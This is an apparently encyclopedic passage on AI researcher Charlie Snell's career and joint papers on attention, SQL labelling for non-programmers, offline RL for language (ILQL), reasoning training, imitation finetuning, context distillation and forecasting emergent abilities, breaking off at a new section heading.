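# Charlie Snell: career and research on language models, reinforcement learning and scaling

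## Career from Berkeley undergraduate to Cursor

Charlie Snell is an AI researcher who works on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. He studied at the University of California, Berkeley, first as an undergraduate and then as a doctoral student, spent time at Google DeepMind as a student researcher, and went on to train coding models at Cursor, a company that makes an AI programming tool. He is known mostly for a 2024 paper with Jaehoon Lee, Kelvin Xu and Aviral Kumar on whether it is better to use computation for a larger model or to let a smaller one work longer on each answer. Much of his other work also bears on that question, and nearly all of it is joint work. His doctoral dissertation, *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* (Snell, 2026), brings most of it together into one argument.

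### Background concepts

Developers build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a vast collection, much of it from the internet. Its error at this task, the pretraining loss, falls in a regular way as developers add data, computation and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Pretraining produces a base model. Finetuning trains a pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces something, a person or a program scores it, and the training pushes the model towards outputs that score well. Test-time compute is the computation a model uses to answer a question after its training is over, for instance by writing out a long chain of reasoning, or by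 drafting fifty answers and keeping the best.

Snell's dissertation begins with the limits of pretraining. Snell points out that scaling laws assume an endless supply of data, while the internet holds a finite amount of text, and that standard models improve too slowly on the hardest mathematics and coding problems with pretraining alone. Game-playing programs had long relied on search. Deep Blue searched through chess moves during play, and AlphaGo surpassed human Go players only after its designers added search to the neural network's initial predictions. Snell describes pretraining as compressing data into a fast, reactive predictor, and test-time compute as slow deliberation that starts afresh with every question. The thesis examines how far one can substitute for the other.

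### Undergraduate research and essays

In his second undergraduate year, Snell became a mentee of Ruiqi Zhong, who was then also at Berkeley. The other mentors he thanks from that time include the Berkeley professors Dan Klein, Jacob Steinhardt and Sergey Levine, and Jason Eisner of Microsoft Semantic Machines. He worked on reinforcement learning for dialogue with Levine and several of Levine's collaborators, and on language with Zhong and Klein. The earliest paper on his homepage is a 2020 workshop paper with Eliza Kosoy, Alison Gopnik and others on a collection of children's handwritten characters.

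In March 2021 he and Zhong, as joint first authors, released *Approximating How Single Head Attention Learns* with colleagues. The paper studies how a model learns to use attention, the mechanism by which it weighs the parts of its input as it produces each word of output. For example, a trained translation model puts most of its weight on the German "Film" when it writes "movie". According to the paper, the model learns this in two stages. Early in training it spreads its weights evenly, so it learns only which words tend to occur together in paired sentences. Once it has learned that "Film" goes with "movie", attending to "Film" lowers its error, so the weights shift there.

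They tested both parts of this explanation. First they froze the weights so that the model could not learn to attend. It still learned word pairings. On a set of film reviews, these pointed to the same words as a normally trained model's attention 53% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. On a small translation set, the figures were 31% and 7%. Then they made word counts uninformative by training a model to copy inputs that were all reshufflings of the same 40 words, so that every word occurred with every other. Some of the 20 runs failed to learn this simple task, but every run succeeded when they drew the 40 words from a pool of 60. The models were LSTMs, an older design than the transformers behind current systems, and they acknowledge in the paper that their simplifying assumptions do not always hold. The paper is a good account of how attention gets started in small models, but probably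 should not be relied on for more than that.

Snell's next paper with Zhong used a method that resembles his later work on test-time compute. In *Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) wanted a program that could describe in plain English how two sets of text differ. For example, if one set held sentences that activate a certain neuron in a network and the other held sentences that do not, a useful description would be "is military-related". GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, could read only a few samples at once, so they showed it five from each set, had it propose a description, and repeated this with different samples until they had 60 candidates. A second model, the verifier, then checked each candidate on 400 random pairs of texts, and the system kept the five that performed best.

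On 54 classification tasks for which people had already written descriptions, a smaller GPT-3 without finetuning or a verifier came close to the human description 7% of the time. Finetuning and the verifier together raised this to 61%, and the largest GPT-3 reached 76%. These figures are somewhat generous because the authors rated the descriptions themselves (without knowing which system had produced each one), counted the best of five, and included near misses as "close". The best system's description had mostly the same meaning as the human one in 31 of the 54 tasks, or 57%. The system also found things that researchers had missed, such as that a dataset several groups had used to test whether models can recognise subjective writing actually contrasted film reviews with plot summaries. In the dissertation, Snell uses the same pairing of a proposer with a verifier as a general description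 of test-time computation.

During 2021 he also wrote for the blog of Machine Learning at Berkeley, a student group. His essays in February and April explained DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. The April essay, *How is it so good ?*, explains why such a system cannot simply predict an image pixel by pixel. A text prompt followed by a 256-by-256 colour image makes a sequence of 196,864 items, far too long for the transformers of the day. DALL-E therefore compresses the image into a 32-by-32 grid of codes and predicts those 1,024 codes. On the question in his title, Snell wrote, "Nobody knows exactly why transformers work so well".

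The June essay, *Alien Dreams*, reached a wider audience. It traces an art scene that grew up around CLIP, a model for matching images with captions that OpenAI had released that January. Within a day of the release, artists and programmers had worked out how to use CLIP to steer a separate image generator towards any phrase they typed. Months later, somebody noticed that adding "rendered in unreal engine", a reference to video game software, made the pictures look much more realistic. Snell preferred to think of CLIP as "something like an alien brain", though "not truly 'intelligent'", rather than take the colder view that its pictures are a statistical average of the internet. The education company DeepLearning.AI mentioned the essay in *CLIP Art*, a short item on the trend.

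### APEL: labelling programs without reading them

Of Snell's early papers, *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, which is about database queries, is the most relevant to the supervision of AI. Zhong and Snell were again joint first authors, with Klein and Eisner. The preprint dates from 2022, and the paper appeared in 2023 at EMNLP, a language-processing conference. Training a model to turn English questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases, requires questions paired with correct queries, and people who can write those queries are expensive. Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022) proposed a system named APEL that gets the same labels from people who cannot read SQL.

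One plausible query for the request "Find the first name of students who have both cat and dog pets" collects the first names of dog owners and of cat owners, then returns the names on both lists. This is wrong because two students can share a first name, but even an expert may not see that from the code. The error is easier to see with a tiny database in which Alice Jones owns a dog and Alice Smith owns a cat. The faulty query returns "Alice" when it should return nothing, and anyone who can read the table can tell which answer is right.

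APEL automates the search for such tables. Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, first produces many candidate queries for a question, and the share of samples that agree on a candidate serves as its starting probability. The system then looks for a small database on which the likely candidates disagree, runs them all on it, and shows the annotator the question, the table and the different outputs. The annotator picks the right output or "none of the above". Since people make mistakes, APEL does not throw out the candidates that gave another output. It lowers their probability by Bayes' rule:

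new probability of a query ∝ old probability × chance of this answer if the query were correct

The authors first assumed that an annotator answers correctly 70% of the time and otherwise picks at random. With three options, a vote for the correct output then has a likelihood of 0.8 under the correct query and 0.1 under a faulty one. If the faulty query started at a probability of 60% and the correct one at 40%, that vote raises the correct query to about 84%. The system stops asking once a candidate passes 90%, or after three questions.

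Most of the technical work went into choosing the database. APEL scores each database by its expected information gain, which is how much the annotator's answer should reduce uncertainty over the candidate queries on average. If all the likely queries return the same result, the gain is zero. The program generates many large random databases and keeps the most informative one. It then deletes rows at random, 5% at a time, while trying to preserve the gain, until at most 30 rows remain. The databases in the human study averaged about eight rows.

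The participants in that study were 11 university students with no computer science degree and no experience of SQL. Together they worked on 240 questions from Spider, a widely used dataset labelled by database experts. The students chose the right option only 72% of the time, but two or three of them saw each question, and APEL combined their answers using an estimate of each person's reliability.

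| Source of the query | Correct queries, all 240 | Correct on "hard" questions |
|---|---|---|
| Codex's first choice | 59% | 43% |
| Non-programmers using APEL | 75% | 73% |
| Spider's original experts | 75% | 63% |

APEL's match with the experts is a less reliable result than its gain over Codex, from 59% to 75%, because the standard was made with APEL itself and could favour it. Two of the authors used APEL to relabel the 240 questions and corrected 61 of Spider's queries, which is where the experts' 75% comes from. The errors were probably real, since the authors kept Spider's version wherever a question was ambiguous, and Spider's corresponding author endorsed the corrections. Many of the faulty queries looked correct. For example, one meant to find the youngest person returned a single name even when several people shared the lowest age.

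The paper places this work in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. People are bad at judging whether a program is right, so APEL has them judge several outputs for particular tables instead, which they do fairly well. A computer chooses the judgements that matter most. This approach has become more relevant as models write programs that are longer than people want to read.

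The method also has limits. The right query was among Codex's candidates for only 88% of the questions, so annotators could not select it for the rest. A mistake that all the candidates share is harder to catch, because the system searches only for inputs on which they differ. An annotator might catch it by choosing "none of the above", but only by luck. The method judges a program only by its outputs, not by its efficiency or readability. Zhong and colleagues did not test whether training a model on the labels improves it, or whether non-programmers cost less than experts. Some of the students said the work was so boring that they would not do it again.

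### Doctorate, DeepMind and the dissertation

Snell stayed at Berkeley for his doctorate, which he seems to have begun in 2022, since his homepage described him as a third-year student when its newest paper was from 2024. He named both Klein and Levine as his advisers on that version of the page, but only Klein on a later version from his fourth year. He also named only Klein in his dissertation, where he thanked Levine among his undergraduate mentors. Levine probably co-advised him for part of the doctorate, and Klein until the end. Snell and Levine continued to write papers together during this time, including one in 2024 about predicting what future models will be able to do.

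Snell was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind during these years, and that work led to his 2024 paper with Lee, Xu and Kumar. Kumar later served on Snell's dissertation committee as an assistant professor, along with Steinhardt and the chair, Klein.

Snell submitted the dissertation in spring 2026. It has three parts, each built from earlier joint papers. In the first, he argues that only more pretraining makes a model broadly more capable, although finetuning can help considerably with a single narrow task. The second part draws on the DeepMind work and covers when test-time compute can replace pretraining. In the third, he presents two methods for doing some test-time computation in advance, because test-time compute makes users wait and repeats the same work across related questions. Besides Kumar and Xu, he names Young Geng, Eric Wallace and Kevin Lin as his close collaborators.

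### Cursor

He already had a job by the time he finished. On his later homepage, he describes his work at Cursor as "training frontier coding agents", which are models that read and edit files, run commands and complete programming tasks on their own. Cursor's research team published the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, about the company's own coding model, in March 2026. It lists him among 54 members of the Composer research team. The list does not show which parts of Composer 2 each member worked on.

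Cursor was changing when he joined. According to Sina's *4个MIT的00后，两年干出全球最火AI编程工具，600亿美元卖给了SpaceX* (2026), its chief executive, Michael Truell, told a meeting of the whole staff on 5 January that the company had to train its own models and could no longer depend entirely on Anthropic's Claude. By June, Sina was reporting a sale to SpaceX for $60 billion, and SpaceX completed the purchase on 14 August 2026. The models menu on Cursor's website, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, lists Grok, the model family of SpaceX's AI division.

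It is unclear whether Snell stayed at Cursor after the purchase. The last dated evidence that he worked there is the March report. He does not appear to have commented publicly on AI risk, timelines or governance.

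## Reinforcement learning for language models

Snell's early work with Levine addressed a weakness of ordinary finetuning. A language model that learns by copying recorded conversations does what the people in them usually did. If most of the salespeople were mediocre, the model will be a mediocre salesperson. Developers can train on only the most successful conversations, but this wastes much of the data, including good moves in conversations that later went wrong. Snell, Levine and their co-authors thought that a model should instead learn how good each choice is. It could then combine the good parts of many imperfect conversations and do better than the people it learned from.

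They also wanted to do this offline, using a fixed dataset. RL usually works by trial and error, which in dialogue means talking to many people or building a convincing simulation of them.

Their first attempt avoided estimating values. *Context-Aware Language Modeling for Goal-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022), by Snell, Yang and three colleagues, with Snell as first author, covers flight booking, where an agent picks a flight from a table that the customer cannot see. When the agent in a recorded conversation had booked the wrong flight, the researchers substituted a table that made the booking correct, so the failed conversation became a good training example. They also trained the model to predict the right booking directly, because it otherwise tended to ignore the table. Task success rose by about 50% over standard finetuning and matched human performance. The substitution only works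 if the customer would have said the same things with either table. Snell and colleagues note that it would fail in bargaining, where the result depends on how the other side responds.

### How ILQL works

Two months later the same group, with Ilya Kostrikov in place of Justin Fu, turned to value learning itself. *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning* (2022) introduced a method called ILQL, which builds on an earlier algorithm by Kostrikov. Snell was again first of five authors, and the paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2023.

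ILQL treats every token (a word or part of a word) as an action. The situation in which the model acts is all the text so far, h. A network learns two quantities:

- Q(h, a) is the total reward to expect if the model writes token a after the text h and then continues well.
- V(h) is the value of having reached h, before the model has chosen the next token.

Q and V depend on each other. Training moves Q(h, a) towards the immediate reward plus 0.99 times the V of the resulting text. V(h) should reflect the best available Q, but taking the highest Q in the vocabulary is risky because most tokens never follow h in the data. Their Q values are guesses, and the highest may just be the most overoptimistic.

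Expectile regression gets round this by using only the tokens that do appear in the record and fitting V to their Q values with a lopsided penalty:

penalty = |τ − 1(u < 0)| × u², where u = Q − V

The term 1(u < 0) equals 1 when u is negative and 0 otherwise. An error therefore adds τ × u² to the loss when V is too low and (1 − τ) × u² when V is too high. At τ = 0.5, V is the average of the recorded outcomes. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best outcome the data supports. The experiments mostly used values from 0.7 to 0.9.

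When the system writes, a second model, finetuned to copy the record, proposes probabilities for the next token. ILQL then adjusts them:

new probability of a token ∝ copying model's probability × e^(β(Q − V))

β sets how much weight the values get. An extra training term lowers the Q-values of tokens that don't appear in the dataset, because the model trained to imitate the data still gives them a small probability.

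In an example with invented numbers, an agent loses points for asking yes-or-no questions. At one point in the recorded conversations, 80% of the questions begin with "Is", which has a Q of −5, and 20% begin with "What", which has a Q of −3. The average is −4.6, but with τ = 0.9 the fitted V is about −3.6. Training uses this higher figure to value the earlier tokens, so they get credit for leading to a good option even though most people did not take it. Q − V is about +0.6 for "What" and −1.4 for "Is". With β = 1, the probability of "What" rises from 20% to 65%, and with β = 4 it reaches 99.9%. V is the same for both tokens and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one, so it affects the choice between them only through its use in training.

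ILQL passes values back in this way, unlike "single-step" methods, which learn the average result of each choice in the record and then pick the one with the best average. Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. In their example, reviews beginning "The movie was" are mostly positive and those beginning "The movie wasn't" are mostly negative, but the most positive reviews also begin with "The movie wasn't". A single-step method avoids that opening because its average is poor, while ILQL can find the excellent continuation and work backwards from it.

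### Test results

The authors used GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019, on three tasks. The first was Wordle, a game of guessing a five-letter word, with data from about 215,000 human games posted on Twitter. The tweets showed only the coloured feedback, so the authors filled in words that fitted it. In the second task, the agent asks questions about a hidden picture and loses a point for each turn until another model can identify the picture. The third was writing Reddit replies that a filter would not flag as toxic, or that a separate model predicted would get upvotes. Higher scores are better on all three tasks.

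| Task | ILQL | Single-step RL | Copying the best examples | Copying everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wordle | −2.13 | −2.23 | −2.38 | −2.61 |
| Picture questions, original reward | −5.21 | −5.14 | −5.07 | −5.25 |
| Picture questions, penalty for yes/no answers | −5.57 | −5.91 | −7.48 | −10.85 |
| Picture questions, penalty for any brief answer | −6.57 | −7.63 | −9.13 | −15.16 |
| Reddit, avoiding toxicity | 0.0 | 0.0 | −0.74 | −3.51 |
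| Reddit, upvotes | 9.83 | 6.23 | 7.06 | 4.87 |

ILQL did much better than imitation when the reward differed from the goals of the people in the dataset. It gained nothing on the original picture task, where those people were already close to optimal. These results strongly support learning values in general, but the support for passing those values back through multiple steps, as ILQL does, is weaker, because single-step RL got most of the same gain on several tasks and tied on toxicity. ILQL also took twice as long to train as ordinary finetuning, and needed three networks for training and two to generate text.

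*LMRL Gym* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2023), a larger comparison, raised more doubts about the backward pass. Snell was third of eight authors, and Levine was last. The paper presents eight multi-turn tasks, each with a fixed dataset and a simulator for testing the trained agent. Five are text games, including mazes and chess. The other three are conversations with a simulated person: Twenty Questions, guessing somebody's home city, and selling a car. On the paper's scale, 50 is the dataset average and 100 is the maximum.

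ILQL scored 99.9 on a maze with full information, against 75.0 for a simpler method that predicts the reward that followed each token in the recorded data. But the simpler method scored higher on all three conversation tasks, by 87.1 to 82.9 on Twenty Questions, 88.0 to 75.0 on the city-guessing task and 57.2 to 46.3 on car sales. The paper suggests that passing values back step by step may be harder to scale when the language is more complex. These lower scores matter because ILQL was developed mainly for conversation. However, the simulated people were small language models and no trained agent had more than 1.5 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger systems.

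### Can value learning scale?

RL researchers had long suspected that value-based methods behave unpredictably as they grow. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, tested this on 12 control and robotics tasks in simulators, with no language involved. Snell was fourth of seven authors, a group that again included Levine and Kumar. The key quantity in their study is σ, the number of training updates per new piece of data. More updates squeeze more out of each piece, so the system needs less data to reach a given score:

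data needed ≈ minimum + (b/σ)^a

The constants a and b come from small runs. From the same runs, the authors could predict how much computation a higher σ would take, and how far to reduce the batch size (the number of examples per update) and the learning rate (the size of each update). They could also predict the best σ for a larger total budget. They checked this by leaving the two largest budgets out of the fit, and the predictions held. They did not vary model size or test learning from a fixed dataset, as ILQL does.

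*Q-learning is not yet scalable*, a June 2025 post by Seohong Park with feedback from Levine and Kumar, argues that Q-learning cannot yet solve long tasks. Q-learning trains each estimate on a later estimate, so errors build up along the chain. Park and his co-authors trained standard offline methods, including the algorithm behind ILQL, on up to 1,000 times the usual amount of data for hard simulated tasks, but none solved all the tasks. Only shortening the chain helped much. ILQL passes values back one token at a time, so a long piece of reasoning would require a chain of thousands of estimates. It is probably a poor fit for today's reasoning models, at least in its original form.

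### e3: training a model to search

Snell's next RL paper on language models, *e3* (Setlur, Yang and colleagues, 2025), used no Q or V. Snell was third of eight authors and Kumar was last. They trained models to reason for longer using GRPO, an algorithm in which the model writes a group of answers to the same problem. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. Training makes every token of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

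The aim was a model that keeps improving when it gets more room to think than it had in training, which most open reasoning models hardly did. The recipe has three parts:

- **Start with a model that checks better than it solves.** If each attempt fails with probability p and the model can recognise a correct answer, then k independent attempts all fail with probability p^k. At p = 0.8, ten attempts bring the failure rate down to about 11%. Without the ability to check, extra attempts are nearly useless. On multiplication, which the base model checked poorly, 16 times as many tokens raised accuracy by 2 points at most.
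- **Learn from wrong answers.** Lowering the probability of a wrong answer also lowers the probability of stopping there. Some of that probability moves to continuations such as "Wait", followed by another check. When the authors removed these updates, the number of attempts stopped growing.
- **Raise the difficulty and the length limit together.** A short limit on hard problems punishes the model for searching, while a very long one makes training noisy. The authors used easy problems with 8,000 tokens, then harder ones with 16,000.

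They applied this to Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 43.8% on AIME 2025, a school mathematics competition, and from 22.2% to 24.7% on HMMT 2025, another competition. These were the best results known for a model under 2 billion parameters, and accuracy continued to improve up to 32,000 tokens. The researchers also say that the model discovers new solutions, because it solved more problems than before when given 32 tries at each. The evidence for this is thin, since the gain on AIME was from 65.2% to 67.2%, less than one of the competition's 30 problems.

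### Composer 2

Cursor, where Snell went to work, used RL on a far larger scale to train its coding model, Composer 2. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the company started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion parameters, and continued pretraining it on mostly code. It then trained the model with RL on coding tasks in an environment that reproduced the Cursor product and its tools, rewarding correct and concise work.

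| Model | CursorBench | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 61.7 | 73.7 |
| Kimi K2.5, the starting point | 36.0 | 47.3 | 65.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.9 | 66.5 | 76.8 |

All these scores come from Cursor's own test setup. Composer 2 gained most on CursorBench, a benchmark the company built from its engineers' work. Its tasks are vaguer and larger than those in public tests, with a median of 181 changed lines, so they may well be more realistic, but they also resemble what the company trained for. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a public test of fixing software bugs, Kimi's developers report 73.0 for their model in their own setup, which would leave Composer 2 with almost no gain.

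The report also compares three versions of a smaller Qwen model, each given a different amount of continued pretraining, followed by a short finetuning and identical RL runs. The lower a version's loss before RL, the higher its reward afterwards. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, a summary on Cursor's website, Rush writes of better base knowledge "reliably translating into a better agent". Three versions of one model are limited evidence for that conclusion, though it agrees with the emphasis on pretraining in Snell's dissertation.

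Composer 2's RL method has little in common with ILQL. ILQL learns from existing data, estimates a value for every token, and adjusts the output of a model trained to imitate the data without changing the model itself. Cursor trained Composer 2 on new attempts and updated all of its parameters. The training method compared several attempts at the same task, much as GRPO does, and gave every token in an attempt credit for the final result. Cursor dropped the step in standard GRPO that divides each advantage by the spread of scores in the group. When all the attempts are equally correct, that division magnifies trivial differences between them.

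### Value-based methods in 2025 and 2026

Most published work on leading language models in these years uses methods closer to Composer 2's. Copying and Q-learning are both attractive when new experience is hard to collect, but a model can easily produce thousands of new attempts at a mathematics or coding problem, and a program can often score them. No developer of a leading model appears to have described using Q-learning like ILQL's, although the largest companies publish little about their training.

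Learned value functions are still used in a supporting role. PPO, the standard algorithm for training chatbots before GRPO, uses one (a "critic") to determine whether a result was better than expected, and *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a newer method, VAPO, that does the same for long reasoning. Critics take a lot of compute, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) found that standard ones do not reliably become more accurate as they get larger. In *Le Critique* (2026), Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison got better results by giving the critic information hidden from the model, such as the correct answer. Their critic beat both an ordinary critic and, where they tested it, GRPO's group average, but only on a model with 4 billion parameters.

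## What finetuning can add to a model, and what it can predict

Snell argues that finetuning adds narrow skills while broad ability comes from pretraining. He bases this on two papers he co-wrote, which he combines in the second chapter of his dissertation. The 2023 paper is about copying ChatGPT, and the 2024 paper is about predicting when new abilities will appear.

### Imitating ChatGPT

In early 2023, developers of open models thought they could take a shortcut by finetuning a much weaker model on answers collected from ChatGPT. Vicuna's developers reported that their model, trained this way, reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality, and many people in the industry concluded that companies with closed models would soon have no advantage. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace et al., 2023) tested whether the shortcut worked. Snell was one of its three equal first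 authors, with Arnav Gudibande and Eric Wallace.

They finetuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT output, mostly from conversations that users had posted online. About 70 paid raters then compared the models' answers to 255 prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The raters judged about 70% of the imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of academic knowledge, coding and factual recall, the imitation models did no better than their base models, and sometimes did worse.

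The 70% figure is weak evidence of ability, because the raters had mostly responded to style and the evaluation left out coding prompts, which crowd workers could not review reliably. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the imitation model also used a list 81% of the time, compared with 13% for the original 13-billion-parameter model. In one example, the imitation model explained an RL algorithm with an overview, a list of differences and a summary, just as ChatGPT had, but its explanation was wrong throughout.

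Finetuning on narrow data worked better. For factual questions, this data was 6,000 question-and-answer pairs that ChatGPT wrote to resemble those in the test. Snell's dissertation adds an experiment on summarising, which used 200,000 summaries by ChatGPT.

| Finetuning data | Factual questions, 7B model | Factual questions, 13B model | News summaries, 7B model | News summaries, 13B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
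| None | 17 | 20 | 22.1 | 27.3 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 | 28.7 | 30.7 |
| Narrow data for the task | 22 | 27 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| ChatGPT itself, for comparison | 31 | 31 | 39.9 | 39.9 |

The factual scores are percentages of correct answers, and the summary scores measure word overlap with a reference summary. On factual questions, narrow data helped the 7-billion-parameter model more than nearly doubling its size would have. The summary scores support the argument less well. Snell calls the gain in these scores from broad data slight, but for the smaller model it was almost as large as the gain from narrow data.

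Gudibande and colleagues concluded that open developers should work on better base models, because scores rose steadily with the size of the base model. However, the smallest model was GPT-2 and the other two were versions of LLaMA, a newer Meta model, so the models differed in more than size. The researchers also agreed with a view they credit to John Schulman, that finetuning mainly teaches a model to draw on what it already knows. If so, training it on answers beyond its knowledge may teach it to guess.

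### Did reasoning models refute the paper?

The evidence hardest to reconcile with the paper came in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, and six smaller models trained to imitate it. DeepSeek had finetuned the smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them R1's worked solutions to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. This imitation clearly improved their abilities. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5%, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models.

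This mostly fits the 2023 finding on narrow data. The examples were concentrated on problems with checkable answers, and the 7-billion-parameter version started from a Qwen model already pretrained heavily on mathematics. DeepSeek also used far more data, probably billions of tokens compared with at most 150 million in the 2023 experiments, because a worked solution often runs to thousands of tokens. Gudibande and colleagues had written that imitation might match ChatGPT broadly if somebody collected an enormous and more varied dataset.

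The results fit less well with the paper's claim that imitation models learn "style, not content", because style and ability are hard to separate in reasoning. A model that picks up R1's habits of trying an approach, checking it and starting again will get more answers right, whereas a confident tone or a neat list doesn't make an answer correct. The model also uses much more computation on each answer, so some of the gain comes from test-time compute.

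Snell's chapter title says that broad improvement "requires" scaling up pretraining, which is a stronger claim than the evidence supports. The experiments tested only one method, directly copying a stronger model's chat output, on models that were small even then. Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that RL with the stronger model's help, or a better choice of examples, might do better. They did show that finetuning on a modest amount of general conversation can make a model look much more capable than it is.

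### Context distillation

A model can also learn from itself. In Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022), in *Learning by Distilling Context*, the starting point is that models do better with long instructions, worked examples and room to reason, but lose the benefit as soon as the prompt is gone. Users therefore pay for the same extra text with every question. The authors trained the model to give the same answer without it, in three steps:

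1. Take an input x, such as an addition problem, and put it in a long prompt. The model, acting as teacher, writes out its working and an answer, y.
2. Strip out the working and keep only the final answer, f(y).
3. Finetune a copy of the same model, the student, to produce f(y) from a short prompt containing x.

In symbols, training raises the average of

log P_student(f(y) | short prompt with x)

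over many inputs x and teacher outputs y. No person has to label the inputs. Teacher and student begin with identical parameters, so everything the student gains comes from the difference between the two prompts. In practice, the authors trained the student to match the teacher's probabilities for each token, which gives a less noisy signal than a single sampled answer.

Their clearest example is adding numbers of up to eight digits. They first finetuned the model T5-small on 500 sums with the working written out. It then got 93% right when it wrote out its working, but 0% when it had to answer immediately. After context distillation, it got 95% right without any working, using an eighth as many tokens. Two conventional ways of training on the same data reached 72% and 61%.

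The method also worked on database queries. With eight examples in its prompt, a code model wrote 28.2% of queries correctly. The student got 27.9% right without the examples, up from 0.3%. Finetuning directly on those eight examples gave only 18.9%. A model can therefore sometimes learn more from a few examples by first having them in its prompt and then training on new questions than by finetuning on them directly.

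Transfer to other tasks was weaker. Distilling addition into a much larger general model raised its accuracy on direct eight-digit sums only from 1% to 17%, and on simple word problems, such as adding up two people's turkeys, from 17% to 30%. The model kept its other abilities, but its training included a large set of general examples to prevent it from forgetting them. The student can also learn only what the prompt enables the teacher to do, so the method mainly reduces the compute needed to use an ability rather than creating a new one.

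Snell and colleagues cite earlier versions of context distillation, including one from Askell and colleagues in 2021, which distilled a fixed prompt mainly to save computation. Their own contribution was to treat it as a general way of learning and to include reasoning and examples. Researchers still use it. *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) credits both papers and distinguishes two forms. In the "off-policy" form, which Snell and colleagues used, the student trains on text that the teacher wrote. In the "on-policy" form, the student writes the text itself and learns from the probabilities that the better-informed teacher gives each token. Context distillation is also one of the two methods in the third part of Snell's dissertation, alongside sleep-time compute.

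### Predicting emergent abilities

The other paper behind Snell's second chapter uses finetuning to make forecasts. On some tasks, models score no better than chance until they reach a certain quality, and then start to improve. Researchers call this emergence. Once a score starts to rise, developers can often predict how it will continue, but before then they have no trend to extrapolate.

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that finetuning on a task makes the improvement start in weaker models, and that more finetuning data makes it start in weaker models still. They reasoned that they could measure this shift in today's models and use it to estimate how capable a future model would need to be to manage the task "few-shot", with only a handful of examples in its prompt and no finetuning.

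They described the score on a task with a line that is flat and then bends upwards:

score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the score at chance level and A is the slope after the bend. E is the point of emergence, the loss a model has to get below before its score rises. E depends on the number of finetuning examples, D:

E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

The researchers finetuned many checkpoints on different amounts of data and fitted A, B, k, α and C to all the scores together. They then set D to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt rather than zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined.

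Suppose k = 0.05, α = 1 and C = 1.75, which are invented values, and the logarithms are natural. With 5,000 finetuning examples, the score starts to rise at a loss of about 2.18. With 500 examples, it starts to rise at 2.06. Setting D to 5 gives 1.83, the prediction for a model that sees only five examples in its prompt. A developer whose best model has a loss of 2.0 could make this prediction before seeing any rise in the few-shot score.

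They tested the formula on checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open series of models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They fitted it to the smallest model alone, which was still at or near chance on all four tasks, and checked its predictions against the larger two. They counted a prediction as successful if it came within 0.1 of the true loss.

| Task | Error in predicted loss | How far ahead the method worked |
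|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 0.041 | 4.3 times the compute |
| GSM8K (school mathematics word problems) | 0.022 | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether a sentence is grammatical) | 0.064 | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning) | 0.003 | 1.9 times |

The last column compares the pretraining compute of the first model past the point of emergence with that of the best model needed for a successful prediction.

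All four predictions passed, but the method is more fragile than the table suggests. In the paper's appendix, leaving out just the latest checkpoint raised the error on CommonsenseQA from 0.003 to 0.985, which makes the prediction useless. Switching from one random draw of the finetuning data to another changed the error from 0.035 to 1.557. The tolerance is also fairly generous, given that the paper's separate forecast for Llama 2, a Meta model, estimated a difference in loss of only about 0.15 between the 70-billion-parameter version and one with 325 billion.

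That forecast concerned APPS, a hard coding benchmark on which every version of Llama 2 scored below 0.2%. Snell and his coauthors predicted that few-shot ability would emerge at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a Llama 2 model of that size, so no one has checked the prediction. In a more practical use of the method, they correctly predicted from the small models alone that the second version of OpenLLaMA, which had different pretraining data, would improve on MMLU earlier than the first.

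Snell and colleagues note that predicting across a fourfold increase in compute is far short of the 1,000-fold increase OpenAI reported for scores that had already begun to rise, and that high-stakes uses may need that much warning. They also acknowledge that they tested only similar transformer models, and that finetuning on one task may reveal less about agents, which have to combine many skills.

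They also don't know why the shift happens. Finetuning might speed up the learning of something new, or it might uncover an ability that was already there. On MMLU, a very small change to the model's parameters moved the point of emergence about as far as full finetuning did, while training only a prompt prefix, with the parameters unchanged, had almost no effect. Such a small change probably couldn't hold much new knowledge, so it seems more likely that finetuning uncovers an existing ability, at least on MMLU. Snell writes that finetuning can introduce abilities that would otherwise take over 90 times as much pretraining compute, but "introduce" may be the wrong word if the ability was already mostly present.

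### Is emergence an artefact of the metric?

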